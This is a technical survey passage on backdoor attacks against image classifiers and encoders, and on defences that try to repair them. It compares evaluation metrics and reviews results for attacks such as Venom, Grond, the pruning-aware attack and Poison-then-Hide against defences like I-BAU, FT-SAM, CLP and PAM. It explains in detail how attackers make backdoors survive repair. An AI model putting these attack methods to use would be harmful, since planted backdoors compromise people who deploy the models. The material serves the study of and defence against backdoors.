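Zhao and colleagues' results for TrojanNN, an attack whose trigger the attacker computes from a trained network, show how much the budget can matter. They strengthened the attack with Venom, their addition to the training loss, and tried eight defences on the resulting CIFAR-10 model. I-BAU lowered ASR to 31% but also reduced accuracy by 3.2 points. None of the other seven lowered ASR below 92%. I-BAU counts as removing most of this backdoor if the budget is 10 points, but it exceeds a budget of 2 points, so under that budget the backdoor counts as surviving all eight defences.

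Both papers measure the accuracy loss relative to the backdoored model's accuracy before the defence, which is usually the only reference a user has. Some attacks already lower that accuracy. Zhao and colleagues' WaNet model classified 85.17% of clean images correctly, 7 points below a clean model, and fine-tuning raised this to 91.36%. A defender could reduce such a model's accuracy by 10 points, leaving it 17 points below a clean model, and still be within the limit.

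### The attack survivability rate

Zhao and colleagues combine ASR and accuracy in a single score, the attack survivability rate (ASuR). Write $\text{ASR}_a$ for the ASR after a defence, $\text{BA}_b$ for the accuracy before it, $\Delta$ for the change in accuracy (negative for a loss), and $\delta = -0.10$ for the limit. Then

$$\text{ASuR} = \begin{cases} 0.95\,\text{ASR}_a + 0.05\,\dfrac{\Delta - \delta}{1 - \text{BA}_b - \delta} & \text{if } \Delta \ge \delta \\[2ex] 0.50\,\text{ASR}_a + 0.50\,\dfrac{\delta - \Delta}{\text{BA}_b + \delta} & \text{if } \Delta < \delta. \end{cases}$$

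When the accuracy loss is within the limit, the score is almost entirely the remaining ASR. A small second term rises when the defence preserves accuracy, apparently because users are then more likely to accept a model that still has its backdoor. Beyond the limit, ASR and the accuracy lost past the limit each contribute half of the score.

For an ordinary BadNets model, plain fine-tuning lowered accuracy from 90.78% to 88.80% and left an ASR of 5.93%. The loss of 1.98 points is within the limit, so

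$$0.95 \times 0.0593 + 0.05 \times \frac{-0.0198 + 0.10}{1 - 0.9078 + 0.10} = 0.0563 + 0.0209 = 0.0772,$$

or 7.72 on the percentage scale that Zhao and colleagues use.

Their Venom-strengthened WaNet model had an accuracy of 85.45%. BNP, a defence that prunes neurons whose activations have unusually low entropy, reduced this to 25.94% and left an ASR of 93.92%. The loss is 59.51 points, so

$$0.50 \times 0.9392 + 0.50 \times \frac{-0.10 + 0.5951}{0.8545 - 0.10} = 0.4696 + 0.3281 = 0.7977,$$

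or 79.77. About two-fifths of the score comes from the ruined accuracy.

Zhao and colleagues justify this by what the defender does next. A defender who sees accuracy collapse will reject the repaired model and go back to the original, in which the backdoor still works. This is plausible for a user who has one defence to try and no other model. But if the user returns to the original model, the attacker keeps its full ASR, and the ASR of the discarded repair no longer matters. The formula instead averages the two, which produces some odd rankings:

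| Model and defence | BA before | BA after | ASR after | ASuR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, fine-tuning | 90.78% | 88.80% | 5.93% | 7.72 |
| BadNets with Venom, CLP | 90.12% | 73.11% | 3.02% | 5.88 |
| WaNet, CLP | 85.17% | 71.37% | 81.43% | 43.24 |
| WaNet with Venom, BNP | 85.45% | 25.94% | 93.92% | 79.77 |
| BadNets, weights reset (hypothetical) | 90.78% | 10% | 10% | 48.8 |

By this score, CLP did better against the strengthened BadNets model than fine-tuning did against the ordinary one, although CLP lowered accuracy by 17 points and fine-tuning by only 2. Under CLP, the WaNet model lost 13.8 points of accuracy and kept most of its backdoor, both of which are bad for the defender. If it had lost exactly 10 points with the same ASR, its score would have been at least 77. The score drops at the 10-point limit because the weight on ASR falls from 0.95 to 0.50, and accuracy would have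 to fall to about 20% before the score recovered. Resetting the weights certainly removes the backdoor, but still gives the attacker almost half the maximum score.

A defender whose first repair fails can also try another. NPD, which inserts a trained filtering layer into the network, reduced ASR on the strengthened WaNet model to 12.80% and raised accuracy to 88.71%. The attack's survival against BNP is therefore hard to count as a success, because the same defender could have used NPD.

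The rule for ruined models affects few of Zhao and colleagues' results. In their main CIFAR-10 comparison, only 4 of the 128 pairings of attack and defence exceed the limit, so the average ASuR stays close to the average ASR. For any one pairing that exceeds the limit, the separate ASR and accuracy figures are more informative than ASuR.

### Choosing a defence's settings

The defender in the WaNet example has no triggered images, so they can't measure ASR or tell that NPD worked best. They can only compare accuracy, so they would choose Fine-Pruning, which gave the highest accuracy of the eight (91.42%) but left an ASR of 61%. The same problem arises when choosing a learning rate or pruning threshold for a single defence. A researcher who picks the setting with the lowest ASR is using information that a real defender lacks.

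Lukas and Kerschbaum solve this by having the defender use their clean images to plant a second backdoor, with a BadNets trigger, in their own model. The defender knows this trigger, so they can measure ASR as well as accuracy and search a grid for the settings that give the lowest ASR within the 2-point limit. Lukas and Kerschbaum repeated the search for each dataset, architecture and amount of clean data, then kept the chosen settings fixed for every attack. Every defence also gets the same tuning effort, so a new method doesn't score better merely because its inventors tuned it more carefully.

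Settings that remove a BadNets patch may not work as well on other triggers. With 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, fine-tuning with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, left an ASR of 13% for BadNets but 64% for the label-consistent attack. With 2,500 images the figures were 9% and 13%, so the mismatch between settings and trigger seems to matter most when clean data is scarce. Fine-Pruning with 500 images still left BadNets with an ASR of 69%, even though the defender had tuned it on a BadNets trigger.

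Sha and colleagues show how much a single setting can change the result. With a tenth of the CIFAR-100 training set as clean data, super-fine-tuning at its standard maximum learning rate of 0.1 left a Blend backdoor with an ASR of 98.8%. Raising the maximum to 0.3 cut the ASR to 0.4%, so a paper that tested only the standard setting would have reported that Blend survives. On CIFAR-10, the same increase lowered the repaired model's accuracy from 91.9% to 88.1%. This 3.8-point drop is more than Lukas and Kerschbaum allow but well within Zhao and colleagues' limit.

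### Low ASR without removal

Even a defence that reaches a low ASR with little loss of accuracy may leave part of the backdoor in the weights. To test this, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, repaired backdoored models and then retrained them briefly on data with a few poisoned images. For CIFAR-10, they retrained for five epochs on 1,000 images, of which one to ten carried the trigger. They kept the number of poisoned images this low because more would have taught even a clean model the backdoor.

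The two controls were a model that had never had a backdoor and a model repaired by "exact purification", in which the defender knows the real trigger and fine-tunes on triggered images with correct labels. The table gives ASR before and after the retraining for ResNet-18 models with a 5% poisoning rate.

| Model | BadNets | Blend | SSBA | LC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.6% → 0.2% | 0.9% → 8.1% | 0.6% → 1.3% | 0.8% → 1.3% |
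| Exact purification | 0.9% → 1.1% | 3.4% → 4.9% | 0.5% → 2.5% | 0.5% → 0.4% |
| ANP | 4.2% → 100% | 0.3% → 54.9% | 0.4% → 82.7% | 0.9% → 97.9% |
| I-BAU | 1.6% → 100% | 5.8% → 100% | 1.6% → 94.0% | 2.5% → 99.3% |
| FT-SAM | 2.1% → 100% | 2.0% → 78.9% | 4.8% → 72.2% | 3.1% → 97.9% |
| FST | 0.8% → 100% | 0.8% → 99.9% | 0.6% → 85.5% | 0.4% → 90.4% |
| BTI-DBF | 1.1% → 100% | 0.0% → 99.8% | 2.5% → 68.6% | 2.6% → 100% |

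The five defences match exact purification when judged by ASR alone, but their models relearned the backdoor from a few images, from which a clean model learned almost nothing. This was true of ANP even though Min and colleagues had selected its best result over a range of pruning thresholds. The effect was weaker in some other settings. On the larger ResNet-50, ASR returned to only 18% both for a BadNets model repaired with I-BAU and for an LC model repaired with FT-SAM.

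Sha and colleagues' super-fine-tuned model also relearned its backdoor faster than a clean model did, but they used much more poison than Min and colleagues. They poisoned a tenth of the retraining data, enough for any model to learn the trigger eventually, so the two models differed only in speed. Min and colleagues' design gives clearer evidence that part of the backdoor remained, because their clean models hardly learned it.

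Even if a repaired model can relearn its backdoor quickly, the trigger does not work until someone retrains the model. An attacker who controls only data would need a second chance to poison the training set, which they might get if the owner keeps fine-tuning on images from the same untrusted source.

Min and colleagues also reactivated backdoors without changing the repaired model's weights. They trained a small network to add a faint disturbance to each triggered image, so that the repaired model would classify it as the retrained copy does. This raised ASR by 66 points on average and had little effect on clean images. Disturbances made for one defence reached an average ASR of 32% on models repaired with the others. Training the small network required a retrained copy and, to avoid finding patterns that fool any classifier, an exactly purified model, as well as the queries to the repaired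 model that Min and colleagues describe as the only requirement.

To explain the relearning, they mixed the weights of the backdoored model, $W_0$, with those of the repaired one, $W_1$, and measured ASR at each point on the line

$$W(t) = (1-t)\,W_0 + t\,W_1, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

For the ordinary defences, ASR rose above 20% once the backdoored weights made up more than half of the mixture. After exact purification, ASR stayed at or below 2% until the backdoored weights made up more than 80%. Min and colleagues conclude that ordinary defences stop at the first solution with a low ASR, which is still close to the backdoored model along this line, and that a little retraining is enough to restore the backdoor.

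Their own defence, path-aware minimisation (PAM), pushes the model farther away. The defender first reconstructs a trigger with BTI-DBF and adds it to clean images with correct labels. At each step they move the current weights $W$ a distance $\rho$ back towards the backdoored model, compute the gradient there, and use it to update $W$:

$$\min_W \; \mathbb{E}\left[L\left(f\left(W + \rho\,\frac{W_0 - W}{\|W_0 - W\|_2};\, x\right),\, y\right)\right].$$

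The shifted model responds more strongly to the trigger, so its gradient keeps weakening the backdoor even after the current model's ASR is low. On the ResNet-18 models in the table, PAM kept the average ASR after retraining to 4.6%, and the repair reduced accuracy from 94.6% to 92.7%. On Tiny ImageNet, the repair reduced accuracy by 4.9 points. A defence that comes closer to removing the backdoor could therefore exceed a 2-point limit on accuracy loss that a more superficial defence meets.

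### What published evaluations test

Most defence papers test a narrow range of cases, although extensive testing would compensate for some of these difficulties. In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences published between 2018 and 2025, almost all at nine leading AI and security conferences. About 73% of the defences relied on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, which has a million photographs in 1,000 classes. BadNets and Blend were the most common attacks. The five most common attacks all dated from 2021 or earlier, as did the five defences most often used as baselines. Only 58% of the defences faced an attacker who knew about the defence and adapted to it.

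Many papers also omit accuracy on clean inputs. At AI conferences, about 65% of papers reported ASR but only 48% reported clean accuracy, and at security conferences the figures were 80% and 39%. The omission isn't always a fault, because some of these papers cover only detection, which doesn't change the model. But if a paper on a reconstruction defence omits clean accuracy, readers can't tell whether the defence removed only the backdoor or also erased the rest of what the model had learned.

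Abad and colleagues ran about 3,000 experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, with four architectures and five attacks. They kept each defence's default settings because they considered this fair and realistic. They acknowledge that this choice probably made several defences look worse than they are. On CIFAR-100 models with no backdoor, I-BAU left an average accuracy of 39.6%, compared with 82.4% for another defence in the same test. On ImageNet-1K, I-BAU and NAD severely damaged accuracy with every architecture tested.

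Lukas and Kerschbaum got a quite different ImageNet result for NAD. They tuned NAD and stopped it once accuracy had fallen by 2 points, so it could not ruin the model, but BadNets still had an ASR of 63% to 71%. NAD fails on ImageNet under both procedures. With default settings it lowers accuracy too much, and with tuned settings and a strict limit on accuracy loss it leaves ASR high.

Abad and colleagues measured how well defences transfer by calculating how far each defence's ASR on a dataset typically lay from its mean across all three datasets. I-BAU was among the three most consistent defences by this measure, even though it left accuracy on ImageNet-1K close to zero. Its ASR varied little partly because a model so badly damaged seldom responds to the trigger either.

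They also repeated one experiment ten times, with a BadNets backdoor on CIFAR-100 at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. Accuracy was stable for most defences, but ASR varied widely between runs for more than half of the defences. Min and colleagues averaged three runs. Lukas and Kerschbaum's comparison of defences used one run for each result, so a backdoor that narrowly passes or fails their 5% threshold might do the opposite in a second run.

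## What control of training adds

An attacker who runs the training can choose the loss and the starting weights and edit the network between passes through the data. Reconstruction defences depend on a backdoor leaving some trace inside the network, such as unusual activations or dedicated neurons, but this attacker can train the network to avoid such traces.

### The pruning-aware attack

Liu and colleagues, who proposed pruning dormant neurons as a defence in 2018, also designed an early attack of this kind. In their pruning-aware attack, the attacker trains a network on clean data, prunes its dormant neurons, and retrains the smaller network on poisoned data. The backdoor then has to share the neurons that clean images use. The user expects the original architecture, so the attacker puts the pruned neurons back and lowers their biases to keep them dormant. A defender who prunes the network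 removes these restored neurons first.

In the face recogniser, about 84% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer stayed dormant on both clean and triggered images. By the time pruning had weakened the backdoor, accuracy on clean faces had fallen below 23%. In the speech recogniser, cutting the attack success rate to 13% reduced accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for the ordinary attack.

Sharing neurons also has a drawback for the attacker. Fine-tuning on clean images changes only the neurons that those images activate, so it can leave a backdoor in dormant neurons intact but should alter one in shared neurons. The table shows the ASR after each defence.

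| Model | Ordinary attack, fine-tuning | Pruning-aware attack, fine-tuning | Ordinary attack, Fine-Pruning | Pruning-aware attack, Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recogniser | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech recogniser | 43.5% | 52.0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Traffic-sign detector | 92.1% | 41.9% | 28.8% | 36.6% |

The traffic-sign results fit this explanation, but the speech results don't, because fine-tuning worked slightly worse against the shared backdoor. Fine-Pruning removed the pruning-aware backdoor from the face and speech recognisers but left more of it in the traffic-sign detector, where any wrong label counted as a success for the attacker.

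Liu and colleagues did not claim that Fine-Pruning would always work. Fine-tuning continues training from weights that the attacker chose, and those weights might lie close to a good solution for clean images that still contains the backdoor. They suggested adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise would erase any backdoor, because it amounts to restarting from random weights, but they did not know how much a defender would need.

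### Venom's loss

Venom uses the training loss, rather than pruning, to make a backdoor share neurons with the clean task. Zhao and colleagues designed it as an addition to existing attacks, so the trigger can stay the same. The attacker first trains a clean model and looks in one of its deep layers for the neurons that matter most for the target class. These neurons respond similarly to most images of that class. The attacker excludes neurons that respond alike to every class and prefers those that also matter for several other classes. A defender who later damages the chosen neurons should therefore reduce accuracy on other classes too.

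The attacker trains the backdoored model on the sum of two losses, $L = \omega_1 L_1 + \omega_2 L_2$. $L_1$ is the loss of the original attack. It includes the ordinary classification loss on benign and poisoned images, and any extra term that the original attack already uses. $L_2$ is what Venom adds:

$$L_2 = \sum_{x \in D_t} \sum_{n \in N} \left\| \frac{\sigma_n(x, f')}{\|\sigma_n(x, f')\|_2} - \frac{\sigma_n(x_{\text{ref}}, f)}{\|\sigma_n(x_{\text{ref}}, f)\|_2} \right\|_1.$$

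$D_t$ contains every training image labelled as the target class, both poisoned and benign, and $N$ is the set of chosen neurons. The clean model is $f$, and $f'$ is the model the attacker is training. $\sigma_n(x, f')$ is the response of neuron $n$ in $f'$ to image $x$, and $x_{\text{ref}}$ is a randomly picked clean image of the target class.

If the target class is aeroplane and $x$ is a bird with the trigger, $L_2$ is small only when the chosen neurons respond to $x$ as they do to a real aeroplane in the clean model. Meeting this condition defeats both assumptions described earlier, because the poisoned image then uses the same neurons as benign images and activates them similarly. If $x$ is a benign aeroplane, $L_2$ keeps its activations close to those in the clean model as the backdoor forms.

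In a convolutional network, a neuron's response is a map with one number for each position in the image. Suppose the map for a real aeroplane is (0, 3, 4, 0). Dividing by its length of 5 gives (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0). A triggered bird with the map (5, 0, 0, 0) becomes (1, 0, 0, 0), and this neuron adds 1 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 2.4 to the loss. A triggered bird with the map (0, 6, 8, 0) adds nothing, although its response is twice as strong as the aeroplane's. $L_2$ therefore matches the pattern of each response but not its strength, so triggered samples only partly match benign ones.

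The two losses are hard to balance because $L_2$ covers few neurons and falls quickly while $L_1$ is still high. Zhao and colleagues therefore start from a partly trained clean model and gradually shift the weighting from $L_2$ to $L_1$ during training.

Calculating $L_2$ requires the model's activations at every training step, and minimising it requires control of the updates. An attacker who supplies only images and labels has neither. Zhao and colleagues state that Venom cannot strengthen poison-only attacks.

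### How much Venom helps

The main experiment tested eight attacks, the seven standard ones and TrojanNN, against eight defences. Zhao and colleagues trained a VGG19-BN network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes), and a PreActResNet18 network on CIFAR-10 only. With no defence, Venom raised ASR by an average of 2.45 points and lowered accuracy by 0.30.

It raised the mean attack survivability rate (ASuR) after the defences from 39.10% to 62.45%. The gain depended a good deal on the network and the dataset. It was about 29 points for VGG19-BN on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 19 points on the traffic signs and 17 points for PreActResNet18.

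It also depends on the defence, as the results for VGG19-BN on CIFAR-10 show:

| Defence | Gain in mean ASuR from Venom | Mean ASR left with Venom | Lowest ASR left with Venom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 49.3 points | 89.6% | 67.7% (BadNets) |
| Fine-tuning | 43.4 points | 77.2% | 42.5% (WaNet) |
| NAD | 35.2 points | 74.9% | 41.2% (WaNet) |
| Fine-Pruning | 34.1 points | 78.8% | 51.4% (Input-aware) |
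| NPD | 31.2 points | 55.1% | 12.8% (WaNet) |
| I-BAU | 25.6 points | 55.1% | 8.2% (SSBA) |
| BNP | 5.8 points | 82.5% | 3.6% (Input-aware) |
| CLP | 4.3 points | 55.1% | 3.0% (BadNets) |

The label-consistent attack (LC) shows how the coupling helps a backdoor survive fine-tuning. A network trained with LC relies on the trigger so heavily that it recognises only about 1% of real images from the target class. Fine-tuning the ordinary LC model raised accuracy on that class to 88.20% and reduced ASR to 26.59%. In the model with Venom, accuracy on the class also recovered, but ASR stayed at 85.72% because the backdoor used the same neurons that the defender had to repair to recognise the class.

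Neural Cleanse mostly failed earlier, at detection, because it judged six of the eight strengthened models clean and so did not modify them. It identified the target class in the BadNets and LC models, but the trigger it reconstructed for BadNets had the wrong position and shape. Pruning 60% of the neurons in the chosen layer eliminated the ordinary TrojanNN backdoor, but the strengthened version still had an ASR of about 100% after the defender pruned 90%.

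Venom's gains were much smaller against BNP and CLP. Most of the ordinary attacks already resisted BNP, which left little room for improvement. After CLP, Venom raised LC's ASR from almost zero to 64%, but lowered BadNets' from 34% to 3% and Input-aware's from 44% to 4%. CLP detects channels that can amplify small changes in the input, and $L_2$ does not limit the strength of a response. That may be why coupling fails to protect some backdoors from CLP, although it would not explain why two of them became easier to remove.

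Even with Venom, half of the attacks on this network had a defence that worked fairly well. NPD reduced the ASR of LC to 22% and of WaNet to 13%, I-BAU reduced that of SSBA to 8%, and BNP reduced that of Input-aware to 4%. None of these repairs lowered accuracy by more than four points. The averages therefore overstate how secure these backdoors are, although a defender would struggle to choose the right defence without knowing the trigger. Blend, however, kept an ASR of at least 91% against all eight defences.

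Zhao and colleagues removed parts of the method to measure what those parts contributed. These results are mean ASuR across all the attacks and defences on the same network.

| Version | Mean ASuR |
|---|---|
| Original attacks, without Venom | 41.1% |
| Full Venom | 69.7% |
| Neurons chosen at random | 58.8% |
| No clean start | 57.3% |
| Fixed weights on the two losses | 50.8% |

Choosing neurons at random kept more than half of the gain, so choosing them carefully matters less than the method's description suggests. Balancing the two losses mattered most. Starting from random weights lowered Input-aware's score to 16%, below its score without Venom. None of these tests removed $L_2$ while keeping the clean start, so they do not isolate how much of the improvement comes from imitating benign activations.

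Applying $L_2$ to several layers at once lowered the score by 8 to 11 points, probably because the gradients from different layers conflicted. Varying the number of chosen neurons from 10 to 150 made little difference.

Zhao and colleagues propose disturbing the model's weights slightly as a possible defence against Venom. They expect the backdoor to fail first because it depends on fewer neurons than the useful skill does, but they did not test this. They also did not test FT-SAM or feature shift tuning, which were designed for backdoors that survive plain fine-tuning.

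### Backdoors that clean training switches on

If coupling a backdoor to a useful skill protects the backdoor, it should last longer when the model learns the skill better. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) tested this on image encoders, networks that turn images into features and that users adapt to their own tasks. The attacker releases an encoder with a dormant backdoor, and the user activates it by fine-tuning the whole network on clean data.

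The attacker first optimises a trigger on several simulated versions of the fine-tuned model, then trains the encoder on the user's likely task and the backdoor together. Finally, they hide the backdoor before release by adding a penalty that keeps the target class's score below another class's whenever the trigger is present. This last step requires control of the encoder's training, and the attacker must also guess the user's task. In one test, the trigger was almost useless (0.04%) after the user fine-tuned on a different set of digits, even though the classes were the same.

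On a ResNet-50 encoder adapted to classify satellite images, ASR was close to zero on release and 87% after clean fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues also saved encoders at different stages of learning the benign task, all with similarly strong backdoors. Those with higher accuracy on the task tended to have higher ASR after fine-tuning (correlation 0.54). However, learning the task did not guarantee a high ASR. An older attack reached 68% accuracy during poisoning but only 12% ASR after fine-tuning. Simpler triggers also lost most of their effect in Poison-then-Hide.

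Fine-Pruning weakened this backdoor without removing it. Pruning the encoder before fine-tuning left an ASR of 60%. Pruning afterwards lowered it to 20% but also reduced accuracy from 93% to 62%. Fine-tuning the pruned model again to recover that accuracy raised ASR to 48%. Zhu and colleagues saw backdoors return in a similar way when they fine-tuned models after adversarial neuron pruning.

CLIP-Inspector, a trigger-reconstruction defence designed for CLIP-based models, did much better. It detected all five CLIP models that Jin and colleagues attacked. Repairing them with the reconstructed triggers reduced ASR to 2.15% and left accuracy at 95.07%.

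### Grond and the neurons that stand out

Many attackers use their control of training to make triggers invisible to people, or to make the features of triggered images resemble those of benign ones, without hiding the backdoor's weights. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 attacks, including some of both kinds, against 17 defences. Every attack failed against at least one defence that repairs the model.

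To find out why, they measured how much each neuron's output changes when the trigger appears, a quantity they call TAC:

$$\text{TAC}_l^{(k)} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \big\| f_l^{(k)}(x) - f_l^{(k)}(G(x)) \big\|_2.$$

$D$ is a small set of clean images, $G$ adds the trigger, and $f_l^{(k)}$ is the output of neuron $k$ in layer $l$. In the four-neuron example, if the backdoor has its own neuron, B, then B has a TAC of 4.9 on birds and every other neuron has a TAC of zero. If the backdoor shares neuron C with the aeroplane class, C has a TAC of 5.0. A shared neuron therefore still stands out, but removing it reduces accuracy more than removing a dedicated one.

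The backdoored networks had some neurons with much higher TAC values than the rest. In tests on ten of the attacks, Xu and colleagues removed the backdoor and kept accuracy high by pruning those neurons. A real defender can't measure TAC without the trigger, but many reconstruction defences seem to find the same neurons indirectly.

Their own attack, Grond, spreads the backdoor out so that fewer neurons stand out. The attacker does this with a step called adversarial backdoor injection, which turns part of the CLP defence into a step of training. After each epoch, the attacker estimates every channel's Lipschitz bound $K_l^{(k)}$ and replaces the weights of any channel whose bound is unusually high for its layer:

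$$\theta_l^{(k)} \leftarrow \text{mean}(\theta_l) \quad \text{if} \quad K_l^{(k)} > \text{mean}(K_l) + u \cdot \text{std}(K_l).$$

Here $\theta_l^{(k)}$ are the weights of channel $k$ in layer $l$, and $u$ sets how unusual the bound must be. Xu and colleagues use the layer's mean because training did not converge when they set the weights to zero. In the next epoch the network relearns the backdoor, but the channels that carried most of it have lost their special weights. Over many rounds, the backdoor comes to rely on small contributions from many neurons.

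To do this, the attacker needs access to the weights after every epoch, which Grond's trigger doesn't require. The trigger is a faint perturbation, optimised on a substitute model to resemble features of the target class. The attacker adds it to correctly labelled images of that class.

The table compares Grond with other attacks that require control of the training or the model. All the results are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The pruning defences were Fine-Pruning, ANP, CLP and RNP, and the fine-tuning defences were plain fine-tuning, FT-SAM, I-BAU, feature shift tuning and BTI-DBF.

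| Attack | Mean ASR after four pruning defences | Mean ASR after five fine-tuning defences | Lowest ASR after any of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-aware | 0.8% | 4.5% | 0% |
| SSDT, which hides differences in features | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| DFST, which works on internal features | 28.4% | 9.2% | 0% |
| DFBA, which edits the weights directly | 5.0% | 54.6% | 0.03% |
| Grond, 5% poisoning rate | 91.7% | 93.4% | 80.1% |
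| Grond, 0.5% poisoning rate | 86.6% | 84.8% | 76.9% |

Control of training is not enough by itself for a backdoor to survive these defences. SSDT's attacker can change the loss, yet SSDT retained almost none of its ASR because it was designed against defences that compare features. The best of the other attacks was Narcissus, a clean-label attack that needs access only to data. Its ASR averaged 84.5% after pruning and 64.2% after fine-tuning. However, FT-SAM lowered Narcissus's ASR to 24%, and Grond's only to about 80%.

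FT-SAM was still the most effective of the nine defences against Grond at all three poisoning rates on CIFAR-10. It lowered the attack success rate to 72% on the German traffic sign dataset, but the rate remained at 95% on a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

Grond needs both its trigger and adversarial backdoor injection. On an InceptionNeXt network, FT-SAM cut the trigger's ASR to 2.4% without the injection step, but ASR remained at 92.0% with it. CLP made almost no difference to either version on this network. When Xu and colleagues kept the injection step but used a small picture of a car as a dirty-label trigger, FT-SAM cut ASR from 100% to no more than 12%. Spreading out the backdoor therefore seems to work only with a suitable trigger.

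Xu and colleagues also added the injection step to other attacks and repaired the models with ANP. The step raised the ASR that remained after repair most for BadNets, Blend, Narcissus, Adap-Blend and AdvDoor, another attack with an optimised trigger. The gains were small for WaNet, Input-aware and Bpp, whose triggers are hard to see. They suspect that such slight changes to an image only have an effect if a few neurons respond strongly, which makes it harder for the attacker to spread the response across more neurons.

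Two defences designed for Grond also failed. In one, Xu and colleagues gave the defender the real trigger and pruned the neurons with the highest TAC values, but this reduced accuracy as well. In the other, they added random noise to the weights and biases of the network's normalisation layers. With the most noise, accuracy fell from 94.2% to 84.3%, while ASR rose slightly to 99.7%. This result counts against the similar defence that Zhao and colleagues suggested for Venom, although a backdoor spread across many neurons may tolerate noise better than one confined to a few chosen neurons.

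CT is a defence that searches the training data for poisoned images. The defender trains a model on the suspect dataset together with randomly labelled clean images. The random labels disrupt ordinary features, so any suspect image that the model still classifies as labelled probably contains a trigger. When 5% of the dataset was poisoned, CT found 2,499 of Grond's 2,500 poisoned images and wrongly flagged 671 of the 47,500 others. At 2.5%, it found only 115 of 1,250, probably because Grond's trigger is made of ordinary class features, which the random labels also disrupt. A user who has only the finished model can't use CT because they don't have the training data.

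### A backdoor confined to a few weights

Lukas and Kerschbaum took almost the opposite approach to Grond with their parameter-controlled backdoor, which confines the malicious training to a small, random subset of the weights. The attacker alternates between updating only those weights on triggered images and updating all the weights on clean images. Since few weights carry the whole backdoor, each should change a great deal.

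This attack targets Pivotal Tuning, a defence by the same researchers that penalises changes to the weights and so discourages the large changes that would remove the backdoor. Grond's attacker avoids unusual channels because several other defences look for them, so the two attacks differ mainly because they target different assumptions.

After Pivotal Tuning with 5% of the training set as clean data, and with accuracy loss limited to 2 points, the parameter-controlled backdoor kept an ASR of at least 75% on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It was also hard to detect, with a detectability of at most 0.66. Lukas and Kerschbaum measure detectability as the probability that their detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

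The low detectability may come from the trigger rather than from control over the weights. A clean-label poisoning attack with the same adversarial trigger had a detectability of 0.68 on CIFAR-10 and 0.55 on ImageNet. But that attacker could deliver the trigger only through data, and Pivotal Tuning with the same amount of clean data reduced the attack's ASR to 1% on both datasets. The two attacks also use different numbers of triggered images, so the comparison isn't exact, but most of the difference in survival probably comes from where the attacker could put the backdoor, since the trigger was the same.

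## Why an attacker with data alone has a weaker hold

Venom, Grond and the parameter-controlled backdoor all need an attacker who can change the model during training. At the end of their 2024 paper on Venom, Zhao and colleagues wrote that making a backdoor planted through data alone survive model reconstruction was still an open problem. They suggested creating poisoned samples that activate the network as benign samples do.

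Matching activations may not be enough for survival, since SSDT, which hides differences in features, kept almost none of its ASR after repair.

### The formal problem

The attacker chooses which samples to alter ($J$), how to insert the trigger ($G$) and what labels to give ($F$). Together these choices produce the poisoned dataset $\tilde D$. Write $T_a$ for the victim's training, where $a$ stands for the architecture, the schedule and the random seed. Write $R_r$ for the defender's repair, where $r$ stands for the method, its settings and the clean images. The attacker's problem is then

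$$\max_{J,\,G,\,F} \; \mathbb{E}_{a,\,r}\Big[\text{ASR}\big(R_r(T_a(\tilde D))\big)\Big] \quad \text{subject to } |J| \le \varepsilon n \text{ and } \text{BA}(T_a(\tilde D)) \approx \text{BA}(T_a(D)).$$

The average covers only repairs that keep accuracy within the stated limit. The constraints cap the poisoning rate at $\varepsilon$ and require the poisoned model to be about as accurate as a clean one.

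Lukas and Kerschbaum define the robustness of a poisoning attack using a "robustness game", in which the defender collects and filters data, then trains, repairs and deploys a model. The attacker acts only during collection, when they receive some images with their correct labels and return poisoned versions.

In Venom, the attacker solves $\min_\theta\, (\omega_1 L_1 + \omega_2 L_2)$ over the weights $\theta$, so they can calculate how a small change to any weight affects both losses and correct the weights at every step. A poison-only attacker can change a pixel, but that pixel affects the weights only through thousands of updates in the victim's training, and affects the final ASR only through the defender's further updates. To calculate the pixel's effect exactly, the attacker would have to differentiate through two training runs that they can't see, so in practice they have to approximate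 those runs with a substitute model.

Zhao and colleagues first wrote Venom as a nested problem of this kind, with one optimisation inside another. Even with full control of training, they replaced it with the weighted sum because the nested version would have taken too long to solve.

Venom's attacker does not know which repair the defender will choose either, but an attacker who has the finished model can test published defences on it and revise the backdoor before release. A poison-only attacker has to choose one dataset that works across many possible values of both $a$ and $r$.

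### What the attacker does not control

Lukas and Kerschbaum based Pivotal Tuning on the argument that a poisoner controls what a model learns but not how its parameters encode that knowledge. Some set of clean weights $\theta^*$ should then lie close to the poisoned weights $\tilde\theta$, with $\|\theta^* - \tilde\theta\|_2 < \varepsilon$ for some small $\varepsilon$.

This assumption is plausible but unproven, because weights that nobody chose might still be far from any clean solution. Lukas and Kerschbaum's experiments mostly support it, since Pivotal Tuning removed the published poisoning attacks they tried but not the parameter-controlled backdoor. But they also designed a data-only attack with several small triggers, and it kept an ASR of at least 35% against the same defence. So an attacker's choice of data can affect how well a backdoor survives, even though the attacker does not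 set the weights directly.

They also count the latent space as part of "what the model learns". On that reading, a poisoner has some influence over the activations that Zhao and colleagues want to match, but several obstacles make this influence hard to use.

One reason is that the attacker cannot add a term to the loss. In the four-neuron example, the backdoor either had its own neuron or shared one with the aeroplane class. Both versions give the same label to every clean image and every triggered bird, so the ordinary loss is almost the same for both and does little to steer training towards the shared version, which is much harder to prune. Venom's extra loss term favours sharing directly. A poisoner can only try to encourage it through the choice of samples, as Adap-Blend's attacker does by leaving some triggered images with their true labels.

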